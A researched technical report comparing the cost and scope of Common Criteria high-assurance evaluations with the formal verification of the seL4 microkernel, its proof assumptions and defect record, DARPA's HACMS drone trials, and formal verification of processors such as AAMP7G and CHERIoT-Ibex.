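These figures cover different things. A vendor pays for its own staff, the laboratory, often consultants and sometimes the certification body. The GAO figures cover what vendors pay for the evaluation, while the EAL6 rule of thumb probably includes much of the engineering and documentation. Reported times also differ because vendors and laboratories start counting at different points. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Vendors include those months, while laboratories start counting when they sign the contract.

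### A kernel of 10,000 lines and a system of 10 million

At $1,000 per line, an EAL6 evaluation of a 10,000-line kernel would cost $10 million (roughly $15 million at 2026 prices), which is 13 to 33 times the EAL4 cost given in the Texas slides. Part of the gap comes from the vendor's own work, which the EAL4 figures may leave out.

For a system of 10 million lines, about the scale of a large operating system, the same rule gives $10 billion. This number is not a useful forecast, for several reasons:

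- The vendor pays for what is inside the boundary. If a 10,000-line kernel enforces the security rules and the other 9.99 million lines cannot bypass it, the vendor can have the kernel evaluated alone. GAO found the same at lower levels, where a product whose security functions sit in a few modules can be cheaper to evaluate.
- Without such a separation, the cost probably rises faster than the number of lines, because every part can affect many others. A vendor could hardly show that 10 million lines are minimally complex, so the realistic outcome is a redesign or no certificate.
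- Some costs do not depend on size. The Arbit data diode contains no software at all, so the rule would put its evaluation at zero. Arbit still had to pay for a formal model, site security, documents and a laboratory.
- A second evaluation of a similar product costs less, because the vendor can reuse documents and results. Smart-card makers depend on this.

The number of units sold matters at least as much as the number of lines of code. A chip maker that sells 100 million chips recovers $10 million by adding ten cents to the price of each, while a company that sells 1,000 specialised gateways would have to add $10,000.

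### Who rewards a higher level?

For many years, EAL4 was the highest level that countries recognized in each other's certificates. The first recognition arrangement, which five countries signed in 1998, covered EAL1 to EAL4, and the current one normally stops at EAL2. Vendors in the United States faced a further obstacle because commercial laboratories could test only up to EAL4, and according to GAO the National Security Agency (NSA) had to test anything higher.

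Few products were certified above EAL4, the highest level that other countries had to recognize. *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article about the American scheme, reports 186 validated products, including 53 at EAL4, three at EAL5, none at EAL6 and two at EAL7. If the standard is right that EAL5 adds little to the cost of rigorous development, cost alone cannot explain the drop from 53 to three. Many vendors may not have been developing rigorously, but they also had little to gain from an EAL5 certificate that other countries were free to ignore.

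American procurement policy has since moved away from levels. Since July 2002, US agencies have had to buy evaluated commercial security products for national security systems, which handle classified information, intelligence or weapons. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the NSA, certifies these products. At the seventh International Common Criteria Conference, NIAP still planned to concentrate on medium and high assurance, though with much less money. In 2013 it stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs, according to *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a page by the equipment maker Black Box. It now accepts only evaluations against protection profiles, so none of the 73 American certificates of 2024 has an EAL.

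*The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a review by the Pentagon's internal auditor, the DoD Office of Inspector General, describes the current rules. Agencies must choose products for national security systems from NIAP's Product Compliant List. The vendor picks an approved profile and one of nine laboratories, and decides with the laboratory which features to test. If a network device also works as a virtual private network, they can leave one of the two uses untested.

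A vendor who wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore needs a profile, and formal models do not help it get listed. If the profile requires exact conformance, the standard also prohibits augmenting an EAL in the same security target.

The profile route gives buyers comparable tests at a lower price, but with much less depth. The laboratory checks the required functions, searches public records for known vulnerabilities and tests for those. This was not enough for two remote-access products from Ivanti, which a laboratory searched for flaws in October 2023. Ivanti disclosed two serious vulnerabilities on 10 January 2024 and three more by 8 February, while attackers were exploiting the first ones. The laboratory did some retesting on 6 February, and NIAP certified both products on 23 February. NIAP officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they had not known about the fifth vulnerability.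 It is unclear whether formal evidence would have exposed the flaws earlier, but it would have taken far longer to produce.

### Evaluations that outlast the product

Even at the lower levels, a product can be out of date by the time its evaluation ends. Daniel Kent, a director at Cisco, said certification should ideally take no more than six months but commonly took 10 to 18, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news report on a GAO audit. Of the 18 federal agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products, ten had found that the evaluated versions were not the latest.

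Vendors still complained about this fifteen years later. Sun and colleagues surveyed organisations in late 2021, and about 60 respondents answered the questions on obstacles to certification. About 61% agreed that evaluation takes too long for the product's life cycle, and 54% that it costs too much for the benefit. A telecommunications company pointed out that cloud software changes every month. The sample doesn't represent the whole industry, because it leans towards Australia and Sun and colleagues recruited partly among people already involved in Common Criteria. However, people who know the scheme well are best placed to judge its costs.

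Starting evaluation earlier would help, but vendors have had trouble doing so. NIAP's director told Route Fifty in 2007 that the agency wanted to evaluate finished products, not ones still in development. Vendors replied that buyers then had to choose between an old certified product and a new uncertified one.

Changing a certified product is more expensive at the top levels. A vendor with a lower-level certificate can often submit only what has changed. At EAL6, a vendor that changes the code must also update the link between code and design, and if the change affects a modelled rule, the vendor must revise the model and its proof. This gives vendors a reason to certify things that rarely change, such as a chip's hardware or an optical fibre that carries light in one direction.

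### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

The United States had already tried to create a market for highly assured computers. In the 1980s the Department of Defense graded computers under the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Above the lowest class, the grades rose from C1 through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Ordinary commercial systems such as Windows NT could reach C2 in a particular configuration. B2 required a formal model of the security policy, and A1 also required the vendor to use formal techniques to show that the specification of the system's trusted part matched the model. A1 was thus a rough predecessor of EAL7.

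Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, explained why evaluated products stayed expensive in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of the 2008 edition of his textbook. Officials had hoped that strong protection would become standard in all major operating systems, enlarging the market and lowering prices. The NSA evaluated products with its own staff at taxpayers' expense. An evaluation could take two or three years, so evaluated products were usually one or two generations behind what companies were selling. Commercial customers did not want them, the defence market stayed small and prices stayed high.

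Only a handful of systems reached A1, all of them specialised products, mostly for military and other government customers. They included Honeywell's SCOMP, a communications processor from the mid-1980s; Boeing's MLS LAN, a network for data at several levels of classification; and a network processor from Gemini Computers.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the world's largest computer makers, tried to build a more general system. Its VAX security kernel was a small layer of software that ran several operating systems on one VAX computer, each handling data of a different classification. Work began in 1981, and by the end of the decade the kernel could run DEC's normal operating systems and customers were testing it. DEC cancelled it in 1990, before the final evaluation. The project's engineers later gave mainly commercial reasons. DEC expected too few sales, and US export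 controls on highly rated systems further reduced the market abroad.

DEC had solved much of the technical problem and paid for most of the engineering before it stopped work on the product. The government would have paid for the evaluation, but DEC had too few customers to justify finishing the product and supporting it for years.

### The separation-kernel profile

A later American attempt also failed. In 2007 the US government issued a protection profile for separation kernels that demanded a mixture of requirements around EAL6 and EAL7. INTEGRITY-178B was certified under it a year later.

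In 2011 the NSA retired the profile and stopped certifying separation kernels against it, explaining that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. That protection also depended on everything around the kernel, including the processor, the boot software, the devices and how an integrator put them together. A buyer would still have had to evaluate the whole system, because certificates for its parts were not enough.

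### Too costly, no buyers or the wrong tool?

Cost matters, but experience with the Orange Book shows that covering vendors' evaluation fees is not enough to fill the top class. Smart-card makers, by contrast, pay for EAL6 evaluations dozens of times a year. What a vendor can afford depends on how many units it sells and how much of the evidence it can reuse. At $1,000 per line of code, an evaluation is expensive for a kernel with a few dozen customers but cheap for a chip used in every passport.

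Weak demand explains more of the cases. It explains why the VAX kernel ended and why there is little interest in levels that other countries do not recognise. By contrast, EAL6 is popular among chip makers whose customers ask for certificates. The data diodes also fit, because a few defence agencies want EAL7 while most customers accept EAL4+.

The NSA gave up on the separation-kernel profile because the evidence did not show whether a complete system would keep secrets. Weak demand does not explain this decision, since the most important buyer had written the requirements itself and at least one vendor had met them. The decision is the best support for the view that a high EAL is often the wrong tool. ProvenRun's move from EAL7 to a broader target at EAL5+ also supports that view.

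The objection is weaker for a data diode, because evidence about the component answers most of the buyer's question. Smart-card chips fall in between. Cost, demand and suitability also affect one another, because a narrow component is cheaper to evaluate and easier to reuse, and the result is more informative to the buyer.

### Why stopping at EAL4 or EAL5 is often sensible

If the buyer mainly worries about attackers, adding AVA_VAN.5 to EAL4 may be a better use of money than a formal model. The industry-led Technical Standards and Common Criteria Task Force made a related argument in 2004. It said US officials wanted EAL4+ for commercial products because of the vulnerability analysis that came with it, and proposed that the government require the analysis directly and drop the level. Vendors had a strong influence on that recommendation, since the co-chairs came from Oracle, Internet Security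 Systems and the US standards agency NIST, but separating attack testing from paperwork is still a reasonable idea.

Evaluations at the lower levels also find faults. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly all products had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. After such an evaluation, a vendor may reduce risk more by hiring testers, fixing reported flaws quickly and replacing old components than by proving properties of a version it will soon replace.

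Critics doubt that the lower levels are worth their current price. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that vendors should spend the money on improving the product instead. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considered EAL1 to EAL5 "not good enough for commercial or military use" and called EAL6 and EAL7 promising but too little explored. Neither critic had much data. GAO found that NIAP had no measure of whether evaluations worked, partly because non-disclosure agreements kept laboratories from sharing what they found. Without such data, a vendor can't show its customers how many flaws an extra level would remove.

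An assurance level that makes commercial sense for the vendor may still leave everyone else worse off, because it doesn't fully reflect the harm to customers and other people. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson argues that software companies compete on features and speed, and so provide less security than a well-informed customer would want. That customer wants less than would be best for society, because a compromised computer also harms other people.

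Anderson also explains why ordinary testing cannot make up the difference in a large product. He imagines an operating system with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is 1%. In practice bugs are not independent, and a single fix can remove a whole class of them, but the attacker still has a large advantage. Anderson advises continuing to use the large commercial product and putting the critical access rules in something simple enough to verify, such as a guard that checks mail passing between two networks.

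## What does the seL4 proof cover, and what did it cost?

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-documented test of Anderson's advice to put the critical rules in something simple enough to verify. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification describes, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

A kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's creators. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel itself has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, which manage memory, processor time and communication between programs. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication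 channel, only if it holds a capability for that object, which is a token that the kernel keeps and checks.

Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and UNSW Sydney finished the first proof on 29 July 2009. They released the code and the proofs as open source five years later.

### From security rules to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) is the standard account of the seL4 proofs, which connect five descriptions of the kernel.

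| Description | What it contains | Link to the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Rules such as "no program changes data without permission" | Machine-checked proof |
| Abstract specification | What each kernel call does, but not how | Machine-checked proof |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | Machine-checked proof |
| C code | The program that developers write and maintain | Automated proof tools |
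| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs | Assumptions about the hardware |

The proofs that link the two specifications and the C code establish refinement, which means that each lower-level description allows only behavior that the one above it allows. For example, an abstract specification can state that the scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, picks some program that is ready to run. The executable specification adds queues of waiting programs, and the C code builds those queues from records in memory that point to one another. The team has to prove that the C code never picks a program that isn't ready and that nothing else in the kernel corrupts the pointers. Proving facts of the second kind, called invariants, took 80% of the effort on the first refinement proof.

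Once refinement holds, many security properties proved about the short abstract specification also hold for the C code. Proving integrity, the rule that no program changes data without permission, took 7.4 person-months this way. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times the effort.

Confidentiality, the rule that no program learns data it has no right to, was harder to prove. If a specification leaves a choice open, code can base that choice on a secret and still meet the specification. The team therefore removed every open choice that a program could observe, and changed the scheduler so its decisions no longer leaked information. They finished the proof in November 2012, after about 41 person-months of work.

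The proof linking the C code to the binary means that users no longer have to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. The team compiles seL4 with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. Separate tools prove that the machine code GCC produced behaves as the C code should. They found no compiler errors, only small differences between how GCC implements C and how the team interpreted it.

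### Beyond EAL7 in one direction

EAL7 requires formal proofs only about the design, while the seL4 proofs also cover the code and the binary. For INTEGRITY-178B's EAL6+ evaluation, Green Hills wrote a proof about a detailed, handwritten model of the kernel and used a careful informal argument to connect the model to the code. Klein and colleagues, who had an interest in promoting their own kernel, point out that a coding error or an update not copied into the model could invalidate that proof.

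seL4's own history gives an idea of how much can go wrong between a design and its code. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144, even though the team had written the code from a design it had already verified. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. Typos were common in the design as well, and many of the simple errors there could crash the kernel or open a security hole. More testing would have caught some of the 144, so the number overstates what an EAL7 evaluation would miss.

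The seL4 project acknowledges that EAL7 covers more in other respects. The laboratory also attacks the finished product and examines all of its code, including the parts the seL4 proofs leave out.

### Reconciling the cost figures

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each verified line of C. Published estimates of the cost range from $127 to $700 per line of code.

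| Work counted | Person-years | Cost per line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, including tools and abandoned models | 25 | About $700 | Klein, 2010 |
| Kernel proof only | 12 | Under $350 | Klein, 2010 |
| Estimate for a repeat by the same team | 8 to 10 | About $230 | Klein, 2010 |
| Kernel, correctness proof and tools | 22.7 | $362 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 |
| Estimate for a repeat with a new kernel | 8 | $127 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 |
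| Security proofs, in addition | 4.1 | $78 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 |

The older figures come from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010). Toby Murray (2015), who co-wrote the 2014 paper, told seL4's mailing list to treat that paper as authoritative.

The 2014 paper divides the 22.7 person-years into 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. Nine of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves about 11 for the proof of seL4 itself, close to Klein's earlier figure of 12. The early total of 25 also included exploratory work and models that the team later dropped.

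Most of the gap between $700 and $362 per line comes from different prices per person-year, since the amount of work is nearly the same in both estimates, at 25 and 22.7 person-years. Over 8,700 lines, Klein's figure works out to about $244,000 per person-year and the 2014 figure to about $139,000. At Klein's rate, the 22.7 person-years would have cost about $635 per line.

The figures "under $350" and $362 therefore measure different things. Klein's figure excludes the tools and uses the higher rate, while the 2014 paper's includes the tools at the lower rate. Microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives "less than $400" and describes it as excluding one-off investments in tools, although the paper's $362 includes them.

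None of the correctness figures covers the whole chain. Adding the security proofs, binary verification, a proof for an optimised message path and work on system set-up brings the total to about 31 person-years, or around $500 per line at the 2014 rate.

### Is that cheap?

The seL4 team usually compares its costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6. According to Microkerneldude, that figure came from Green Hills and covers everything from design to certification. The seL4 figures don't include certification. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because Common Criteria mostly concerns security properties and verification is only one part of an evaluation. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part, and that correctness in general is at least as hard to prove as one security property. That seems reasonable, but nobody has published what it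 would cost to take seL4 through a full evaluation.

Klein and colleagues estimate that a conventionally built kernel of seL4's size, with no assurance, would take about four person-years, and that a verified repeat would take eight, or twice the effort. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, estimate that a repeat would cost around $200 per line, which they consider comparable to low-assurance software. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on verified kernels. Both estimates for a repeat assume a team that already has the tools and experience, and few such teams exist.

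Changes also cost money. Klein and colleagues give several examples:

- A new system call that combined a short series of existing ones took a day to write and less than a week of proof work.
- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A redesign of how programs reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke many invariants and cost about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

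In return, the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. The proofs grow with the kernel. They had reached 480,000 lines by 2014, and Heiser now puts them at well over a million.

Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would take about four times the work. Dividing a system into independent modules reduces the effort, but a microkernel has few internal boundaries because its functions depend on one another. In 2010 Klein thought a full correctness proof for millions of lines of code was infeasible. He proposed instead designing a large system so that its security depends on only a few thousand lines.

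### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the results hold:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines of handwritten Arm assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, must be correct. Other processors need a similar amount.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines must load the kernel and put it into a consistent starting state.
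- **Hardware.** The processor must work as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Hardware management.** The assembly code must handle the caches correctly, along with the processor's table of recent address translations.
- **Devices with direct memory access (DMA).** Network cards, disk controllers and similar devices can write to memory without going through the processor. They must be absent or behave properly, because a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel.
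- **Leaks outside the model.** For confidentiality only, the hardware model must include every channel through which information can escape. The Foundation acknowledges that it doesn't, since timing channels are missing.

The treatment of virtual memory also depends partly on human judgement. The kernel controls the address translation that its own memory accesses go through. The team proved a set of conditions that keep this safe, but the completeness of that set has not been checked by machine.

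The Foundation considers an error in the proof checker much less likely than a failure of one of the proof's assumptions. The checker, Isabelle/HOL, relies on a small core of trusted code, and a separate program can recheck its results. The Foundation's judgment is sound, because attackers try several things that the assumptions exclude. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone makes the processor misbehave by overclocking it, irradiating it or using Rowhammer.

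The DMA assumption is the first one system builders encounter. Many machines have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach, and seL4-based systems use it to contain untrusted drivers. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes the IOMMU into account. Builders must therefore either verify the drivers of DMA devices or rely on an unverified mechanism to contain them.

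### Which versions have proofs in 2026

seL4 runs on many processors and boards, and the proofs hold only for particular combinations of hardware and settings. The table combines the Foundation's list from May 2026 with two results that Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, announced later in the year.

| Processor and setting (one core) | Proofs |
|---|---|
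| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 board | Correctness of the C code, integrity, confidentiality, binary, system set-up |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 8M Mini board | Correctness of the C code |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines, two boards | Correctness of the C code |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Correctness of the C code, integrity, confidentiality (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Correctness of the C code, integrity, confidentiality |
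| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Correctness of the C code (June 2026) |
| 64-bit x86 | Correctness of the C code |

"Time budgets" refers to the mixed-criticality setting, in which the kernel limits how much processor time each program can use. A car maker might use it to run the brakes and a media player on one chip. This setting has not yet been proved on 64-bit Arm. The most complete chain of proofs, which extends down to the binary, is for an older 32-bit processor. seL4 has no security proofs for the x86 processors in ordinary PCs and servers.

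No multicore version of seL4 has a proof. This is a serious gap because almost all current phones, servers and car computers have several cores. A proof that assumes the code runs alone doesn't hold when another core can change the same memory halfway through an operation. The team plans to avoid much of the difficulty with a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028.

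The proof's coverage has grown. A 2024 seL4 Foundation presentation listed 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and the roadmap now lists verification support for all Arm platforms.

### The defect record

Nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The integrity proof has the same record. The Foundation says developers have found defects in multicore versions, support for Intel's virtual machines, boot code, and assumptions about hardware and compilers, none of which were verified.

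Recent releases provide examples of these defects. Version 13 fixed a crash in multicore Arm systems that run virtual machines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reported an error in the bookkeeping for Intel virtual machines that let a program crash the kernel in every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0.

A third case is closer to the verified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible kernel crash on 32-bit Armv7, the architecture with the most complete proofs. If a program asked the kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer mapped, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel. The proofs assume that cache handling is correct. The release also fixed several other problems that the team found while proving the time-budget setting.

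Later in 2026, seL4 17.0.0 came out after an audit of unverified configurations and of code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of the problems, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

The Foundation has an interest in a clean record, but the code and proofs are public and outsiders do report flaws, as the company Neutrality did with the Intel error. The defects also cluster in the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, although the same people wrote all of it to the same standard, which suggests that the proofs make a difference. Still, the record includes only departures from the specification. If the developers had specified behaviour they didn't want, the proof would still hold for code that implemented it, which is one reason the team continues to test verified code.

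### A drone and a helicopter under attack

The most realistic trials of seL4 came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fisher describes its two platforms in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. Researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. A "red team" of professional penetration testers assessed the vehicles' security at the start and attacked them again as the work progressed.

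According to DARPA (2025), the red team could at first take over the systems remotely. The engineers then rebuilt the software around seL4. *SMACCM*, the project diary of the research group Trustworthy Systems, records a successful helicopter flight in July 2015 with seL4 on the mission computer. In August 2015 the quadcopter gained a mission board running seL4. The board handled communication and encryption, and ran Linux in a virtual machine for the red team to attack.

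*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) calls the helicopter's conversion a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. The engineers kept existing Linux software, running it in virtual machines on top of seL4, and separated the components so that a break-in to one could not spread to the others.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, while attackers tried to compromise it. They had root access (full administrator rights) inside part of the system. The attack did not affect the aircraft's safety, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board, which it cites as a sign of its confidence in the software.

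The trials support the claim that attackers who fully control one component can't use it to reach the flight controls. The seL4 proofs guarantee this isolation, and in the trials it held on real hardware with existing software. Four years later DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and according to Heiser nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

The trials support broader claims less well. Comparing the first attack with the last doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel, because the engineers also used languages that rule out common errors and generated much of the system from a verified model of its architecture. A team working for a limited time may also miss flaws that a determined government would find. And isolation doesn't help if a trusted component obeys a harmful command. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) discusses security flaws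 in MAVLink, a protocol for communicating with drones, and presents its attack model as a threat to the HACMS approach.

### Why a verified kernel does not make a verified system

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* (2022), Andronick warned seL4's users that the version they download may not be verified, and that even with a verified version they may build a system that doesn't isolate its parts. Andronick also noted that a verified system can still contain bugs, because proofs have assumptions and a limited scope.

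Klein's 2010 paper illustrates the second warning with a box that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks, A and B, one at a time. The networks may be hostile and may cooperate, but the box must not let any information pass between them. Its web interface and router each run on a separate copy of Linux, which has about a million lines of code. The design assumes both copies are hostile. Apart from the kernel, security depends only on the router manager, a program of about 2,000 lines. When the user switches from A to B, the router manager destroys the copy of Linux connected to A, clears the network cards, and starts a fresh copy that can reach only B and the terminal.

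This design works only if seL4 enforces the boundaries, the router manager does its job, and each program starts with exactly the right capabilities. The seL4 proofs cover only the first condition. The third is easy to get wrong because a diagram of a few boxes becomes a long list of kernel objects and permissions, and one misplaced capability could connect the networks. When Klein wrote, his team had not yet proved that its abstract security model matched that list. The team later built a tool that sets up a system from a formal description and proved the tool correct, but the Foundation lists this proof only for the i.MX 6 version.

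The security properties also hold only if the system's builder meets certain conditions. For example, confidentiality holds between groups of programs that take turns on a fixed schedule, not between any two programs. A system that doesn't meet this condition can leak information even if its kernel is fully verified.

Building on seL4 is also hard. The kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". He writes that most successful deployments either involved seL4's creators closely or came from companies that hired several UNSW graduates. Ready-made systems built on the kernel are starting to change that. The Chinese car maker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024. LionsOS, an operating system from UNSW, consists of small modules, which its team expects to finish verifying in 2027. A customer's own application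 would still need checking. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, writes in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

### No Common Criteria certificate

No seL4-based product appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate at any level. The seL4 Foundation's certification page explains how the proofs could support an evaluation but names no product that has been through one.

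One member of the seL4 community argued in the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* that the verified kernel "could easily be EAL7, if someone bothered to get it certified", and that the multicore version might reach EAL6 with difficulty. Klein argued that with a machine-checked proof, an evaluator needs to examine only the specification at the top and the model of the C language at the bottom. The model doesn't depend on the product, so certifiers could validate it once and reuse it for many evaluations. Potts and colleagues proposed that certification schemes should demand proofs down to the binary for the most critical systems.

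Nobody has certified seL4 at the highest assurance level, for good reasons. A certificate would apply to one version on one processor, and seL4 had three major releases in 2026, the last two with security fixes. The proofs would provide much of the development evidence, but a sponsor would still have to pay for the attack testing, site inspections and documents. The NSA, the most likely customer, stopped certifying separation kernels in 2011, and few governments are obliged to recognise certificates at that level. Companies that use seL4 in cars or military systems have other standards to meet.

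A vendor may instead seek certification without a proof of its code comparable to seL4's, as the German company Kernkonzept did with L4Re, a microkernel from the same family. Germany's BSI certified L4Re's separation kernel in 2025, and sec-certs' *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel CC Version 1.0.1* lists it at EAL4 with additions. A buyer who must have a Common Criteria certificate can therefore choose L4Re but not seL4, although the mathematical evidence for seL4 is far stronger.

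## How much of a chip can be formally verified?

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as a formal model predicts. For a small processor, engineers can now prove much of that assumption, because a circuit's logic can be analyzed mathematically, just as a program's can. But such a proof covers only the design, not the silicon made from it or the power that silicon draws while it runs.

### From instruction set to silicon

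A processor design starts with an instruction set, which defines what each instruction does. Designers then write a circuit description, usually in a language such as Verilog or SystemVerilog, that specifies what every register holds after each clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the description into a list of logic gates. Other tools place the gates and draw the masks, the stencils through which the factory prints each layer of the chip.

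| Stage | What a check can establish | Method | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | A rule holds for every program, such as "no program can widen its own access to memory" | Theorem proving | Whether the rules are the right ones; timing |
| Circuit description | The circuit carries out each instruction as specified | Model checking or theorem proving | Features that the specification omits |
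| Gate list | The gates compute the same results as the description | Automated equivalence checking | What the gates leak as they switch |
| Masks | The shapes match the gate list | Automated comparison of the layout with the gate list | Whether the factory uses these masks |
| Finished chip | The chip passes tests, and samples match the layout | Electrical testing, microscopy | Changes that neither method detects |
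| Physical behaviour | Resistance under a simplified model of leaks or faults | Specialised tools, attacks in a laboratory | Effects outside the model |

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small processor that one researcher took from theorem to layout. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may implement. The proof checker Lean verified the step from the specification to some of the circuit's parts. For later steps, including the one to the gate list, Hickey used a solver that searches for inputs on which two circuits differ. Lean could not check those steps because, as of August 2026, no public tool could import general Verilog into it.

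Proofs cover only some of the chip. Of its 11,212 logic cells, 12.9% came from a generator that Hickey had verified in Lean, and 61.9% came from circuit code that AI agents wrote. The chip does not exist yet and is due for delivery in May 2027.

### AAMP7G: proof of a partition

The American avionics company Rockwell Collins built the AAMP7G processor for aircraft and military systems. The processor can run several programs in separate partitions, each with fixed time slices and its own areas of memory. Microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside the processor, controls switching between partitions, and no software can reach it. The company therefore had to prove only that this microcode works and that no other microcode touches its data.

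*A Robust Machine Code Proof Framework for Highly Secure Applications* (Hardin, Smith and Young) describes the proof. The company wrote a security policy, an abstract model of the partitioning system and a detailed low-level model. The theorem prover ACL2 checked that the abstract model enforces the policy and that the low-level model corresponds to the abstract one. NSA evaluators, rather than ACL2, reviewed the low-level model against the real microcode. They could do this because the model matched the microcode line for line, according to *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* (Wilding, 2006). The definitions and lemmas ran to hundreds of pages.

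In May 2005 the NSA certified that one AAMP7G could handle data from unclassified to top-secret codeword at the same time. The certificate was the NSA's own rather than a Common Criteria one, but the agency had modelled its formal requirements on the design evidence for EAL7.

The proof also covers only the separation of partitions, which an AAMP7G could maintain even if it added numbers wrongly. Rockwell Collins later modelled the whole instruction set in about 100,000 lines, but it validated that model by running the processor's acceptance tests on it.

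### Ibex: a processor checked against its instruction set

Ibex is a small open-source RISC-V processor for embedded devices. Microsoft's version, CHERIoT-Ibex, adds hardware capabilities, which resemble seL4's but replace ordinary memory addresses. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it gives access to, and permissions. A program can reduce a capability's limits or permissions but never extend them.

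Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues proved this design correct against its formal instruction set specification in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025). They built a tool that translates the specification into SystemVerilog, so that specification and circuit could run side by side in a model checker, a program that searches all possible states for a violation. Most of the proofs use induction over time, in which the checker shows that a property holds for the first few clock ticks, and that whenever it has held for a few ticks in a row, it also holds on the next. Together, the proofs show that, given the same starting state and inputs, the circuit and the specification exchange the same sequence of reads and writes with memory, however long they run.

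The work exposed around 30 bugs, four of which let a program widen a capability. In one, the circuit checked an access by subtracting its width from the capability's upper limit. With a limit of 0 and a width of four bytes, the result wrapped round to a number near the top of memory, so accesses outside the capability's range passed the check. CHERIoT-Ibex was still an early design, so ordinary testing would have caught some of the bugs. But the same method found a flaw in the memory protection of the original Ibex, which its developers had already tested extensively.

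Ploix and colleagues are open about the limits:

- They did not prove the instructions for multiplication and division, which need different tools.
- Debug mode, errors on the memory bus and some control registers are outside the proof.
- Memory must respond within ten clock ticks.
- The specification is their own modified copy of the published one.

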